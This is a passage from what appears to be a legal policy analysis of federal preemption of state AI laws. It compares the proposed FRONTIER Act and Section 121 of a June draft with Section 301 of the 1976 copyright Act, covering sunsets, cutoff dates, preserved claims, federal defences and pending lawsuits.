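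This weakens one of the sponsors' reasons for the sunset. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan expected it to make Congress review "relevant case law" and changes in technology, but there might be little case law to review. A six-year ban would produce more, but it would also keep states from responding to several more generations of AI models. The sponsors also wrote that AI policy could be "built to last" only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A three-year ban would give companies little lasting policy to rely on.

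### A date or a subject as the boundary

The date in Section 301(c) was clear but arbitrary. The FRONTIER Act instead lists three subjects, which correspond to the risks that worry Congress but leave room for dispute over borderline cases.

An AI statute could still use a date to settle which state *laws* survive, by preserving every one in force on a certain day. Companies would know which state laws they had to obey, but the statute would reward the states that acted first and prevent the others from copying them. Congress did something similar with car emissions in 1967, when it displaced the states' rules but let California, which had regulated first, seek a waiver to keep its own. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that manufacturers adapted to the two standards.

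The best objection to a cutoff date is that AI changes too quickly. A law preserved because it existed in 2026 might suit the models of that year but few later ones, and the state might be unable to strengthen it. A list of subjects is therefore probably a better main boundary than a date. But the FRONTIER Act also needs a date to determine which state obligations count as "new".

### Gaps left on purpose

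Some gaps may be worth keeping. Hung (2026) argues in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that good AI regulation depends on local experiments. The paper's first example is Portland, Oregon, which restricts private businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public, with exceptions such as unlocking a personal device. If the rule works badly, Portland can change it and other cities can avoid it.

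Thierer replies that states cannot act as laboratories when one or two large ones set the standard for everybody. He wants Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models and bias audits, but would let states regulate AI in policing, schools and elections. His objection is strong for rules on training, since a company cannot easily train a separate model for each state. It is much weaker for Portland's rule, because a shop can follow it in Portland and ignore it elsewhere.

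State experiments have also been more useful to Congress in AI than they were for old recordings. In 2018 Congress mostly extended federal rules to the recordings and borrowed little from state law except on ownership. The June AI draft borrowed safety rules from California.

Even a narrow gap in preemption can leave states room to experiment. According to Tushnet's notes from the 2026 Berkeley symposium, the law professor Marketa Trimble said that after a court held Maryland's law on library e-books preempted, Connecticut tried another method. It barred libraries from signing e-book licences that contained certain restrictions. But nobody knows whether such laws are valid until a court rules.

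### Examples in the text

Congress deleted the list of preserved claims from Section 301 in 1976, and courts then relied on a committee report that still described the list. The sponsors of the June draft risked a similar problem, because Trahan's office gave its examples of preserved laws only in a question-and-answer document, which a judge would not have to follow.

Putting examples in the statute would give courts firmer guidance. If Congress named the state laws it meant to displace, that could also settle disputes such as the one over Colorado's SB 189. Bullock thinks a clarifying amendment like this would win the June draft more support.

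But judges may read meaning into whatever a list of preserved claims omits, and new kinds of claim will appear after Congress writes it. The Justice Department raised a more serious objection in the 1970s when it warned that including misappropriation as an example could defeat the preemption rule. Similarly, if an AI statute preserved "product liability" without qualification, a state could pass a detailed code on how to train AI models and call it product liability. Congress could reduce that risk by preserving the named claims only where they also apply to products other than AI.

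### Federal defences to preserved claims

Until Congress settled the point in 2018, it was unclear whether federal defences applied to state claims over old recordings. Fahringer warned that states could strike a different balance from Congress on almost every major question of copyright policy.

An AI statute should answer the similar question of whether a developer that obeys the federal rules has a defence when an injured person sues under state law. A clear answer would help companies buy insurance and help victims decide whether to sue. But a broad defence could defeat most of the claims the statute was supposed to preserve.

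Fair use is also a poor model for such a defence. A finding of fair use is a judgement that a particular use of a work is lawful, while publishing a safety plan on time shows only that the company published it. But it would be unfair to hold a developer liable for omitting a safeguard that a federal official had examined and forbidden. Congress could limit the defence to cases where the government had decided the specific question before the jury, which is roughly the line the Supreme Court drew between *Geier* and *Williamson*. The September Senate draft would make this choice urgent by giving the government power to block models, because a developer would argue that the government had approved any model it chose not to block.

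### Lawsuits already under way

The 1976 Act preserved state claims over conduct that began before it took effect. This protected people who had relied on the old law, but it also allowed old disputes to continue, as the 2018 ruling on California's art resale royalty showed.

The wording of Section 121 that McGuireWoods quotes would have barred states from enforcing the laws it covered. Suppose a developer broke California law by failing to report an incident in May 2027, and Section 121 took effect in July. If California sued in August, it would be enforcing a law that was no longer in effect, even though the law was in effect when the developer broke it. The official section-by-section summary mentions no exception for earlier conduct. Adding one would be fairer to states and to people who had already been harmed. Companies could object that they would have to defend cases under the old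 state laws for years, perhaps for longer than the ban lasted.

The sunset creates the same problem in reverse. The Center for American Progress distinguishes a moratorium, which pauses state laws, from preemption, which replaces them. Section 121 combined the language of preemption with a moratorium's time limit. When it expired, a state might claim that its old law had automatically revived, and might even try to punish a company's conduct during the three years. The company would answer that it could not have broken a law that Congress had forbidden the state to "continue in effect". Congress could prevent both disputes by stating whether the old laws revive and, if they do, that they apply only to later conduct.
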